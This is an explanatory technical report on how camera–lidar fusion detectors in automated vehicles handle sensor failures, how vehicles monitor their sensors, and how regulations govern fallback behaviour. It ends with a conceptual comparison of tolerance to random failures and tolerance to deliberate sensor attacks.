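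Without lidar, ReliFusion scores 24.6 mAP, and with a 120° view 44.9. Most of the improvement comes from a different module, which combines image features from several moments:

| Modules added in turn | Clean | 120° lidar view | No lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.4 | 5.1 |
| Combining several moments | – | 36.6 | 17.2 |
| Attention between the sensors | 68.3 | 40.3 | 20.4 |
| Reliability scores | 70.6 | 44.9 | 24.6 |

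The reliability scores add 4.6 points with the narrow view, but they also add 2.3 on clean data, where there is no damage to detect. Perhaps half of the 4.6-point gain therefore comes from judging reliability. Each sensor also gets only one score per frame, so the score can't reflect a lidar that works well ahead but detects nothing behind.

Some networks assess camera data in finer detail. *RAF* (2026) describes a detector for bad weather that estimates the reliability of every image pixel and suppresses the unreliable regions before fusing the image with lidar and radar. The detector doesn't yet assess the reliability of the lidar or radar data. The panoptic segmentation network that Mohan describes estimates uncertainty from differences between features and uses it to set how much it relies on its image features. Under sensor failures, its score falls by 1.2 points, compared with about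 5 for a competing network.

Agreement between the sensors is another possible signal. Wu (2026), in *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors*, tested it on pairs of colour and infrared drone images. The detector computes seven statistics, including how strongly the two sets of features correlate, and passes them to a router. Under simulated damage, it kept on average 95.0% of its score on undamaged images, compared with 92.0% for a detector whose router received only the fused features. It is unclear whether this works for lidar, since a point cloud and an image differ much more than two images do.

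### Repairing a detector that already exists

The Post Fusion Stabilizer, from March 2026, leaves the original detector unchanged. Dong and colleagues at the University of South Florida, a different team from the one behind nuScenes-C, insert it between the fused grid and the layers that predict boxes. It has 3.3 million parameters and works in three steps:

1. It rescales the features to correct changes that affect the whole grid, such as those caused by dark images.
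2. It predicts a reliability between 0 and 1 for every grid square. The training target is the share of the square's lidar points that survived the simulated damage. If the square had no points to begin with, the target is 1.
3. Two small networks use this map to compute corrections, which the stabiliser adds mainly where reliability is low.

The stabiliser changes almost nothing at the start of training, which protects the detector's accuracy on clean data. Adding it to the MIT version of BEVFusion raised mAP from 69.2 to 69.5 on clean data, from 58.8 to 63.2 with very dark images, and from 12.1 to 17.5 with severe lidar beam loss, while increasing processing time by 8%. The NDS figures are less useful because the unmodified detector's clean NDS is 59.7, far below the 71.4 reported in other papers.

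The target for the reliability map counts only lidar points, so the map does little for damaged images. With dark images, adding the second step raised the score by only 0.4 points, while the first step had raised it by 2.6. With few lidar beams, the score of 17.5 is half that of a camera-only BEVFusion.

Most of the tests used the same eight kinds of damage that the stabiliser had trained on, so a small road test is better evidence that it works on new data. On 200 frames from the team's own vehicle, which had one camera and one lidar, the stabiliser raised BEVFusion's mAP from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night.

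*ModalPatch*, also from March 2026, describes a module that handles short sensor interruptions without changing the original detector's weights. The module relies on other software to flag missing data and can't detect damage itself. Once data are flagged as missing, it predicts the missing features from the previous six frames and estimates how uncertain the prediction is at each location. It then gives uncertain locations less weight when it combines the camera and lidar features.

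The tests removed each sensor's data independently at random. At a drop rate of 50%, both sensors are missing in a quarter of the frames, a case that the other designs can't handle at all. The module raised the mAP scores as follows:

| Detector | 10% drop rate, before → after | 50% drop rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CMT | 60.5 → 68.0 | 27.2 → 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 62.9 → 68.7 | 27.9 → 44.1 |
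| UniBEV | 59.7 → 62.7 | 35.5 → 46.3 |
| BEVFusion (Liu) | 60.7 → 63.4 | 27.7 → 31.4 |

Most of the gain at the 50% rate comes from predicting from past frames, which adds 13.2 points for CMT and 6.6 for UniBEV. The uncertainty estimate adds only 1.0 and 1.4 points, respectively. This may be partly because the formula multiplies each attention weight by $1-\text{softmax}(U)$, where $U$ is the uncertainty map. If the softmax runs over the whole map, its values add up to 1 across thousands of squares, so most would be close to 0 and most attention weights would barely change.

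Part of CMT's gain may also reflect a weak baseline. With cameras alone, the CMT in these tests scored 0.3 mAP, whereas Yan and colleagues measured 38.3. The interruptions were also short, averaging two frames at the 50% rate. In a longer interruption, the module would have to predict features from its own earlier predictions, and the errors would probably build up.

### When the judgement fails

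Damage that the router has not trained on can mislead it badly. Dong and colleagues ran MoME on very dark, noisy images and on images with simulated raindrops on the lens. The mAP scores were:

| Detector | Clean | Dark images | Rain on lens | All images black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Liu) | 69.2 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| BEVFusion with the stabiliser | 69.5 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 63.8 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
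| MoME | 72.1 | 44.6 | 50.7 | 63.8 |

MoME scores highest on clean data and lowest with dark or rainy images. Replacing the dark images with black ones would raise its score by 19 points, because the router would then send every query to the lidar decoder. Dong and colleagues don't report where the queries went, but many must have gone to a decoder that used the images. The stabiliser does much better with these images, but it only restores BEVFusion to about its accuracy without cameras.

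Sparse lidar data cause the same problem. MoME scores 30.5 with one beam left, lower than the 42.5 it scores with no lidar. The router presumably still finds enough lidar features near each query to choose the combined decoder. Distant objects have few points even in an undamaged scan, and the training label for those scans is "both", so sparsity alone doesn't distinguish a damaged scan from an undamaged one. In the severe beam-loss test by Dong and colleagues, MoME scored 23.1, below CMT's 32.6.

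Frozen data may be impossible to detect this way, because MoME's router uses data from only one moment, which can't show that an image has stopped changing. Grace-BEV's router receives only lidar features, so it can't respond to a camera fault.

Routing also assumes that at least one sensor is good. *SpikeOcc* states this assumption. MoME's three probabilities always add up to 1, so the router has to choose a decoder even if all three would produce bad boxes. Zhang and colleagues simulated snow that damages both sensors' data. At the second-highest severity, CMT scored 7.5 mAP and BEVFusion with Grace-BEV scored 12.1, close to the lidar-only CenterPoint's 11.9. At the highest severity, no detector scored above 2.6. ReliFusion's two reliability scores could in principle both fall when both sensors are degraded, which might serve as a warning, but Sadeghian and colleagues didn't test this.

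## How does a vehicle notice that a sensor is failing?

The reliability weights inside a detector such as MoME change how it uses sensor data, but they don't alert the rest of the vehicle when a sensor has a problem. Monitors outside the detector do that. Every monitor misses some faults and sometimes raises false alarms.

### Device status and data flow

Many sensors measure some of their own working conditions, such as temperature, supply voltage and, in a spinning lidar, motor speed. These readings reveal an overheating circuit board or a slowing motor, but not mud on the cover or a bent bracket, because those faults leave everything inside the housing working normally.

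The receiving computer can check the data flow without help from the sensor. If a lidar should deliver ten scans a second, the software counts the scans that arrived in the last second and measures the age of the newest one. This catches several faults listed by Possenti and colleagues, such as ageing circuits that drop frames or stop the output, and connectors loosened by vibration. The check misses a frozen image that keeps arriving with new timestamps. Comparing successive images would catch that, because noise makes live images differ slightly even when nothing in the scene moves.

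A sudden fall in the number of lidar points can indicate a failed laser or a blocked window. But a lidar records far fewer points in open countryside than on a street between buildings, so a threshold low enough to avoid false alarms in a field will miss the loss of a few beams in town.

Autoware, the open-source driving system that Shahriar and colleagues attacked in simulation, includes monitors of both kinds. According to its documentation, one program watches a data stream and reports an error if the stream stops, never starts, or slows far below its expected rate. Another requests temperature and motor speed from Velodyne lidars. The documentation advises against using the second program to decide whether a lidar has failed, because its requests often time out.

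### Dirt on a lens or lidar window

Dirt on a lidar window prevents normal echoes from a patch of directions, and the patch stays fixed relative to the sensor as the vehicle moves. Autoware's blockage monitor arranges each scan as an image, with one row per beam, and looks for areas with no echo. It reports an error when these areas cover more than a set share of the image for a set number of frames. Open sky returns no echo either, so the upper beams can look blocked even when the window is clean. According to the documentation, the method also has trouble with sparsely scattered dust.

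Software can check a camera by looking for a patch that stays dark or blurred while the rest of the picture changes. This works poorly when the vehicle is parked and nothing in the picture moves. It also misses a thin, even film of dirt, which lowers the contrast everywhere, much as fog does. Film and fog both make detection worse, but cleaning the lens helps only with the film.

### How many false alarms are too many?

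A monitor that runs 10 checks a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the vehicle will have about one false alarm every 28 hours of driving. Someone who drives an hour a day would get about one a month, which may be tolerable. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 10 hours a day, would get 360 a day. The rates add up across monitors, so a vehicle with twenty of them would have a false alarm about every 1.4 hours.

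Few monitors are that accurate on a single check, so the software can wait for several alarms in a row. If each check has a false-alarm probability $p$ and the checks are independent, requiring $k$ consecutive alarms gives about $36{,}000\,p^k$ false alarms an hour. The price is delay. If a check detects a real fault with probability $d$, the average number of checks until the alarm is

$$\frac{1-d^k}{(1-d)\,d^k}$$

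With a false-alarm probability of 1% per check, the trade-off looks like this:

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms | Average delay, $d$ = 98% | Average delay, $d$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 an hour | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| 2 | 3.6 an hour | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 3 | One every 28 hours | 0.3 s | 1.4 s |
| 4 | One every 2,800 hours | 0.4 s | 3.0 s |

Requiring three alarms in a row before reporting a fault cuts a mediocre check's false-alarm rate to one in a million, and adds only 0.2 seconds of delay when the fault is obvious. For a subtle fault, the average delay rises to 1.4 seconds, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 21 metres.

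The table is too optimistic because real checks are not independent. Low sun or an unusual tunnel can trigger the same false alarm for many frames. Suppose 1% of checks still give a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed immediately by another. Requiring three alarms in a row then leaves about 29 false alarms an hour, instead of one every 28 hours.

### Alarms for calibration drift

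Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, describe a monitor that decides only whether a camera and lidar are still aligned, without estimating the error. It works as follows:

1. The software projects the lidar points into the camera image, using the stored calibration.
2. Two small networks convert the image and the projected points into features. Training makes the two sets of features similar at each position if the calibration is right, and different if it is wrong.
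3. A third network examines both sets and gives the probability of a miscalibration.

The team added artificial errors to KITTI recordings. In training, errors of up to 2 centimetres and 0.3 degrees counted as calibrated, and errors of 4 to 10 centimetres and 0.5 to 5 degrees as miscalibrated. For the main test, they used a separate drive of 4,541 frames and compared their monitor with two earlier methods. The false-alarm figures below follow from the published accuracy and recall, which imply that half the test samples were miscalibrated:

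| Monitor | Miscalibrations detected | Precision | False alarms on good samples | At 10 checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCCNet, adapted for detection | 94.0% | 88.8% | About 12% | About 4,300 an hour |
| Wei and colleagues | 99.1% | 92.0% | About 9% | About 3,100 an hour |
| Tahiraj and colleagues | 98.2% | 100% | None | None seen |

The monitor's 92% precision depends on half the samples being faulty. On the road, where nearly every frame is properly calibrated, the same monitor would give almost one false alarm a second.

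The new monitor's perfect precision is encouraging, but the test is far too small to establish a false alarm rate of one in a million. The 4,541 frames cover less than eight minutes of driving at KITTI's ten frames a second. Even if the frames were all independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,500 (at 95% confidence), or 24 false alarms an hour. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million good frames without a false alarm, or 83 hours of driving. The good samples were also easy, with errors of at most 5 millimetres and 0.1 degrees, so the test doesn't show how often a harmless drift of 0.2 degrees would set off the alarm. In a further test with errors in the camera's own parameters, such as focal length, the monitor detected 88 to 93% of the errors, and about 1% of its alarms were false.

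A check takes 26.5 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, so the monitor can respond within a frame. For slow drift, the vehicle can instead average the results of many checks. *RLCNet* (2025) uses a network to estimate the calibration error in every frame and smooths the estimates with a weighted moving average. Its mean errors are below 0.25 degrees and 1.5 centimetres, small enough to flag the larger drifts in the benchmarks. A sudden knock to a camera needs a faster alarm than slow drift does, so one averaging time won't suit both.

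Comparing a camera with a lidar can show that one of them has moved, but not which one. It also misses the tilt of a roof rack that carries both sensors, because they stay aligned with each other. *FlowCalib* (2026) instead checks the lidar's alignment with the vehicle, using the apparent motion of static objects. When a car drives straight ahead, parked cars and walls should move straight backwards in the lidar data. If the lidar has turned by 1 degree, they also seem to drift sideways, at about 26 centimetres per second when the car drives at 15 metres per second. The method needs no other sensor, but it works only while the vehicle is moving.

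An automatic correction to camera–lidar alignment can add more error than the drift it is meant to fix, so *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) proposes a confidence check that the correction must pass before the vehicle applies it. The evidence so far comes from simulated drift.

### Statistical checks for gradual degradation

Smoke or dust can slowly ruin a lidar's data while every scan still arrives on time. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for this kind of degradation on a ground robot in tunnels. The robot used lidar to estimate its position and switched to radar after the monitor raised an alarm.

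For each scan, the software computes twelve numbers, including the number of points, their density, the strength of the echoes and the distance between the lidar and radar position estimates. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses and reconstructs these numbers for the last 100 scans. The team trained it only on clear-air data, so it reconstructs unfamiliar sequences badly. The software raises an alarm when the average of the latest 50 reconstruction errors exceeds a threshold, which the team set at the error that 1% of the clear-air training sequences exceeded. Because the network runs only when a new scan arrives, a separate check raises an alarm if the newest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

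In one smoke-filled tunnel, the alarm came at 78 seconds, which was 52 seconds before the lidar data went stale. The lidar position estimate was eventually off by about 18 kilometres, so switching to radar was clearly right. Without the point counts and density figures, the alarm came only at 125 seconds, so the early warning evidently depended largely on these simple statistics.

The alarm came 52 seconds before total loss, but measuring the detection delay would require knowing when the smoke began to spoil the data. At five scans a second, the average covers 10 seconds, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time. A large error would push the average over the threshold sooner, but a car would still need to average over a much shorter period, and would probably need a stricter threshold to limit false alarms.

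Mukherjee and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The robot switched to radar in both smoke runs, and they report no unnecessary switch in two runs through clear air, one of which was apparently the run used for training. Even there, the system's position differed from the lidar estimate by 1.2 centimetres (root mean square), though the two should have matched exactly if it never switched. The radar and lidar estimates were 6.5 centimetres apart, so brief false alarms totalling about 3% of the run would explain the difference, but so could small errors in matching up the data streams.

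Other monitors examine the detector instead of the sensor data. *TRIM* (2026) describes one that follows a lidar detector's internal activations over several frames to predict when the detector is missing objects. It needs no changes to the detector, and on nuScenes it identified failures better than a matching monitor that used single frames. It probably struggles with objects that return no points, since the activations may then look the same as they would for an empty road.

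### The dispute over Tesla's visibility warnings

In October 2024, the US road-safety agency NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), detects when glare, fog or dust impairs its view and warns the driver in time. FSD relies on cameras alone, so the vehicle can't compare its images with lidar or radar data. Device diagnostics and data-rate checks also help little, because a working camera still delivers images on time in fog.

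Tesla developed a degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) finds that, in the crashes reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

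On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is a more serious stage. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA said its concerns applied to both the original and the updated detection system, and it added six more incidents for review.

Tesla has described its system very differently in public. NHTSA's next letter to the company, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), quotes a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla has also said that a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA asks for the tests behind this claim and a list of the vehicles that have the new processing.

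The nine crashes aren't enough to judge how well the monitor works, because they don't show how often it gave a timely warning and the driver avoided a crash. NHTSA also thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In its letter, NHTSA asks for much of the missing information, including counts of true and false alarms, alarm thresholds, and the time from when an obstruction comes into view to when the system recognises it and alerts the driver. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, since even a correct detection is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

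False alarms matter here too. In the letter, NHTSA asks which updates reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real impairments. NHTSA sent the letter on 2 July 2026. The same day, it closed a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

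Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including the one about false braking. The investigation was then still open, and NHTSA had not ruled on whether the system is defective.

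## What does an automated vehicle do after a sensor fails?

Once a monitor raises an alarm, an automated vehicle can continue on its remaining sensors, continue under restrictions, ask a human to drive, or stop. Restricted driving, for example at lower speed or without lane changes, is called a degraded mode. A stop should end in a minimal risk condition. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

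Those rules let a vehicle continue operating normally after a component fails, provided it maintains a minimum level of safety. If one of several lidars fails and the others cover the same area, little changes. If the only lidar fails, the cameras still cover the area but detect much less in it, so the vehicle has to restrict its driving or stop. Fog or road spray can also degrade several sensors at once, so extra sensors do not always provide much backup.

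### Who has to respond?

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "fallback" for the response to a failure or to conditions the system can't handle. The levels differ mainly in who is responsible for it:

| Level | Normal driving | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while a human supervises | The human, at once and possibly without a warning |
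| 3 | The system, under limited conditions | A human who must be ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, under limited conditions | The system, which must reach a minimal risk condition by itself |
| 5 | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system, as at Level 4 |

A Level 4 robotaxi may have no one aboard who can drive. The EU rules allow a remote operator to help it but not to drive it. After the vehicle has stopped, the operator can ask it to move itself to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h.

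### How fast can it drive with a shorter sensing range?

A vehicle should be able to stop within the distance over which it reliably detects obstacles. If $v$ is its speed, $t$ its reaction time and $a$ its braking deceleration, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

and the highest speed that a sensing range $d$ allows is

$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, this gives:

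| Sensing range | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 2 m/s², on a slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) |
| 40 m | 16 m/s (58 km/h) | 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) |
| 30 m | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) | 10 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 15 m | 9.1 m/s (33 km/h) | 6.8 m/s (25 km/h) |

Halving the range from 60 to 30 metres lowers the speed limit by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. But these limits apply to stationary obstacles. If an oncoming car is in the same lane and brakes equally hard, both vehicles have to stop within the same 60 metres, so each can drive at no more than 13.6 m/s.

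The vehicle is most exposed just after the failure, before it has slowed down. Suppose it is driving at 20 m/s when its detection range drops from 60 to 30 metres. Slowing to 13.6 m/s takes about 2.1 seconds and 37 metres, including the reaction time. If a stationary obstacle first becomes detectable 30 metres ahead at the moment of failure, the vehicle will hit it at 15.5 m/s if it brakes at 4 m/s², or at 8.9 m/s if it brakes at 8 m/s². Software that keeps track of objects detected before the failure reduces this danger, but it has no record of a pedestrian who has just stepped out. Any delay in detecting the failure increases the danger.

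### Ten seconds on the remaining sensors

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed rules on sensor failure. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists while a human stays ready to take over.

The system must continuously check itself for failures and for loss of detection range. For example, after the car starts, the system should have detected at least one object at or beyond the manufacturer's declared range. A lidar behind a dirty window could fail this test even if its scans arrive on time.

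If a failure leaves the system unable to meet the regulation, this sequence follows:

1. The system immediately asks the driver to take over and continues to drive. It may slow down.
2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning more urgent and adds a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.
3. If the driver hasn't responded, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the first request. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
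4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The driver can't reactivate it until the next engine start.

A car that held 130 km/h for the 10 seconds would cover about 360 metres, then another 160 metres while braking. The remaining sensors would have to support 19 seconds of driving. At 60 km/h, the whole sequence would take about 14 seconds and cover about 200 metres.

The system may skip the wait after a "severe" failure, but the loss of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. The rules therefore seem to be written for cars that can lose any one sensor and still drive safely for at least 10 seconds. A fusion detector that finds nothing without lidar would need an independent backup to do this, such as a second lidar or a separate camera-only detector. A detector trained with missing sensors could help during this period even if it isn't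 accurate enough to finish the trip.

The regulation also requires a longer detection range for a higher top speed, with at least 46 metres for 60 km/h, 60 metres for 80 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. These figures assume braking at 5 m/s². At 70 km/h and above, they leave roughly half a second for reaction before braking starts, close to the assumption in the example. When conditions such as weather shorten the range, the system must adapt, for instance by slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

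### Faults and insufficient performance

The engineering standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, such as a lidar whose circuit board fails. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as when a lidar gets no echo from a wet black car. The EU rules make nearly the same distinction, between "functional safety" and "operational safety".

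A fusion detector that has lost its lidar falls under both standards. The broken lidar is a fault, so the ISO 26262 analysis has to cover how the vehicle detects the loss and what it switches to. The other standard covers performance after the switch, such as whether the remaining cameras can find a pedestrian at night when they and the network are working as designed.

The UN lane-keeping rules cover this second kind of hazard in one sentence: a single perception malfunction without a failure "should not induce" a hazardous event. This wording is weaker than the "shall" used in most of the sensor-failure clauses, but manufacturers must still demonstrate that their design strategies are safe.

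### Newer rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since added physical tests for automated parking. In one, testers cover the sensors that watch the vehicle's path while it is driving, and in another they cut a sensor's data connection. These tests reproduce the blocked and missing sensors in the benchmarks, but to pass, the vehicle has to react safely rather than keep its detection accuracy. Stopping may well be enough, since automated parking is limited to 30 km/h. At that speed, a car with the reaction time and braking in the example stops within 13 metres.

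In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

The new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after release, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how or where. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, gives stopping in the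 lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot as examples. Another proposal that GlobalAutoRegs lists would have manufacturers report failures that reduce redundancy, which could show how often vehicles lose a sensor without crashing.

China's rule for Level 3 is more specific. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires the vehicle to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The vehicle should preferably stop at the roadside, but it may stop in the lane if a severe failure makes the lane change unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

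The United States has not yet settled how it will use the global text. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the relevant agreement are expected to begin bringing such rules into national law, but may give written notice that they cannot. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' association, objects to a clause under which automated vehicles "shall not cause collisions". It argues that no driving system can meet an absolute rule, and names obscured sensors among the inherent limits. That argument is fair when a vehicle's view is suddenly blocked, but weaker if the vehicle has had a poor view for a minute and has not slowed down.

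### What operators disclose

Robotaxi and truck companies describe their backups in general terms. Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle carries 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping views. Waymo also describes backup steering, braking and power, and a second computer that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails. Small wipers keep some of its sensors clean.

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, builds its public safety case on five main claims. One is that the vehicle is "fail-safe", meaning acceptably safe when something breaks. In 2022, the company demonstrated a truck that pulled over to the shoulder on its own when it had system problems.

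Such descriptions show that the companies plan for sensor failure, but an outsider can't check whether the reduced speed is safe without detection ranges for each combination of working sensors. The number of sensors is also only a rough guide to how much backup a car has, because four lidars can't replace one another if each is the only one that covers the area beside its corner of the car.

In arguing for fewer crash reports, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that modern automated vehicles "may become undrivable" after minor damage to sensors or electronics. If so, they respond to some sensor failures by stopping and waiting for help rather than completing the trip in a degraded mode.

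### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping keeps a vehicle from running into anything, but other vehicles can still hit it. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 185 metres to stop. If a robotaxi has stopped in the lane just beyond a bend, that driver may not see it in time.

Stopping on the shoulder is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car needs working sensors to get there. The UN lane-keeping rules allow a lane change only if no failure limits the system's ability to make it safely. If the car detects nobody behind, it must also assume that a fast vehicle is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, so a shorter rear range rules out more lane changes. A car that can no longer sense what is behind it may therefore have to stop in its own lane, where detecting traffic from behind matters most.

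Many vehicles can also stop at once. Early one morning in April 2023, five Waymo cars halted in dense fog on a San Francisco street and blocked traffic. Fog can limit perception without any hardware fault, and it affects every vehicle in the area, so vehicles that each stop as a precaution can together block a road.

The worst documented case happened on 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic to reduce risk, dragging her about 6 metres and injuring her further. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. The draft of the global rules published in early 2026 required vehicles to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs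 otherwise. The Alliance objected that help can take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States.

The new UN rules may still leave some dangerous stops unreported. SAE, the body behind the automation levels, notes in a proposal that the rules require no report when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place or when conflicts with other traffic occur as it comes to a stop (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants crash reports to include whether a relevant system failed, whether the vehicle asked for a takeover or began a minimal risk stop, and how many miles the fleet drove. With those details, investigators could begin to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of driving on.

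### Why a benchmark score can't decide it

CMT scores 38.3 mAP without lidar. This score is not the percentage of objects detected, and it can't be used to set a safe speed, which depends on how far away the vehicle can reliably detect whatever is in its path.

The nuScenes benchmark is of limited help because it scores the detection of cars only up to 50 metres away, pedestrians up to 40 and traffic cones up to 30. A vehicle with the reaction time and braking in the example needs 40 metres to stop from 16 m/s (58 km/h). At any higher speed, even a perfect nuScenes score wouldn't show that the vehicle could detect a pedestrian early enough to stop.

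Average recall also doesn't show whether a detector misses the same object repeatedly. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses 30% of pedestrians in each frame. If the misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing a given pedestrian for half a second, or five frames in a row, is $0.3^5$, about 0.24%. If instead it misses the same 30% of pedestrians in every frame, perhaps because they wear dark clothes at night, the chance is 30%. Recall is 70% in both cases. Sensor failure probably causes many repeated misses, since a missing lidar affects every frame.

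A vehicle may not need to stop immediately even if its detector gets a low score. It may have radar or a second detector that the benchmark leaves out, and stopping where it is may be more dangerous than driving on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving on cameras alone is ten times as dangerous per second as normal driving, and standing in a motorway lane is a hundred times as dangerous. Driving for 30 seconds to reach a safe lay-by then carries as much risk as 300 seconds of normal driving, while waiting five minutes in the lane carries as much as 30,000 seconds. If the car had a wide shoulder beside it, stopping there could easily be safer than driving on, even with the same detector and score.

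## Why might tolerance of failure not carry over to attack?

Weighing whether to stop or drive on after a sensor fails assumes that the failure happened by chance, but an attacker can choose which sensor to disturb, how and when. A detector that copes with nearly every failure may still have a weakness that an attacker can find and use repeatedly.

### Average case and worst case

Benchmarks measure tolerance of failure as an average. Let $x$ be a scene, $f$ the detector and $c$ a fault drawn from a distribution $C$, such as the list of corruptions in a benchmark. Then

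$$T_{\text{failure}} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P_x\big(f(c(x))\ \text{is correct}\big)\big]$$

Tolerance of attack is the worst case over the set $A$ of everything an attacker can do to the data:

$$T_{\text{attack}} = P_x\big(f(a(x))\ \text{is correct for every}\ a\in A\big)$$

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) draws the same contrast for image classifiers. In its second formula, the same small change is applied to every image, while in the version here the attacker can choose a new one for each scene.

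A high $T_{\text{failure}}$ doesn't guarantee any minimum $T_{\text{attack}}$. Suppose 10,000 faults are equally likely and the detector finds a pedestrian under 9,999 of them. Its tolerance of failure for that scene is 99.99%, but an attacker who can produce the remaining fault will hide the pedestrian every time. The set $A$ can also contain changes that no accident would produce, such as a cluster of lidar points in the shape of a car. If $A$ includes every fault in $C$, a detector that withstands every attack also withstands every fault, so $T_{\text{attack}}$ can't exceed $T_{\text{failure}}$.

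Physical limits make $A$ smaller than the set of all possible changes to the data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks, that a device for faking lidar echoes can inject only a limited number of points within a narrow angle. Faking an object less than 5 metres from a modern lidar remains difficult.

### A detector that adds evidence

Suppose a detector adds up the evidence for a car from each sensor and reports a car if the total is above 1.5. For a real car, the lidar contributes 2.0 and the camera 1.0. If the camera is missing, it contributes nothing, and the lidar's 2.0 is still enough to report the car. But if an attacker makes the image look like empty road, the camera contributes negative evidence, which can bring the total below 1.5 and cause the detector to miss the car.

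| Situation | Lidar | Camera | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Found |
| Camera missing | 2.0 | – | 2.0 | Found |
| Camera attacked | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | Missed |

The detector tolerates a camera drop perfectly, but an attack on the camera alone hides the car. With lidar evidence $l$ and threshold $t$, the detector still detects the car after a camera drop if $l > t$. Under attack, it detects the car only if $l + c_{\min} > t$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest camera evidence the attacker can produce. In this example, the attacker has to lower the camera evidence to −0.5 to hide the car. A camera-drop test can't show whether this is possible, because it only sets the evidence to zero.

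### Which attacks look like failures?

Zhang, Luo and colleagues sort the attacks in the literature into 34 types. The table arranges some of them, along with forged timestamps, by how closely the resulting data resemble a failure:

| Attack | What the detector receives | Closest failure | Should tolerance transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a lidar with electromagnetic interference | No points | Lidar drop | Yes |
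| Shining a strong light or laser into a camera | A washed-out or distorted image | Overexposure, camera drop | Largely |
| Forging timestamps | Data from an earlier moment | Late or frozen data | Yes, for similar delays |
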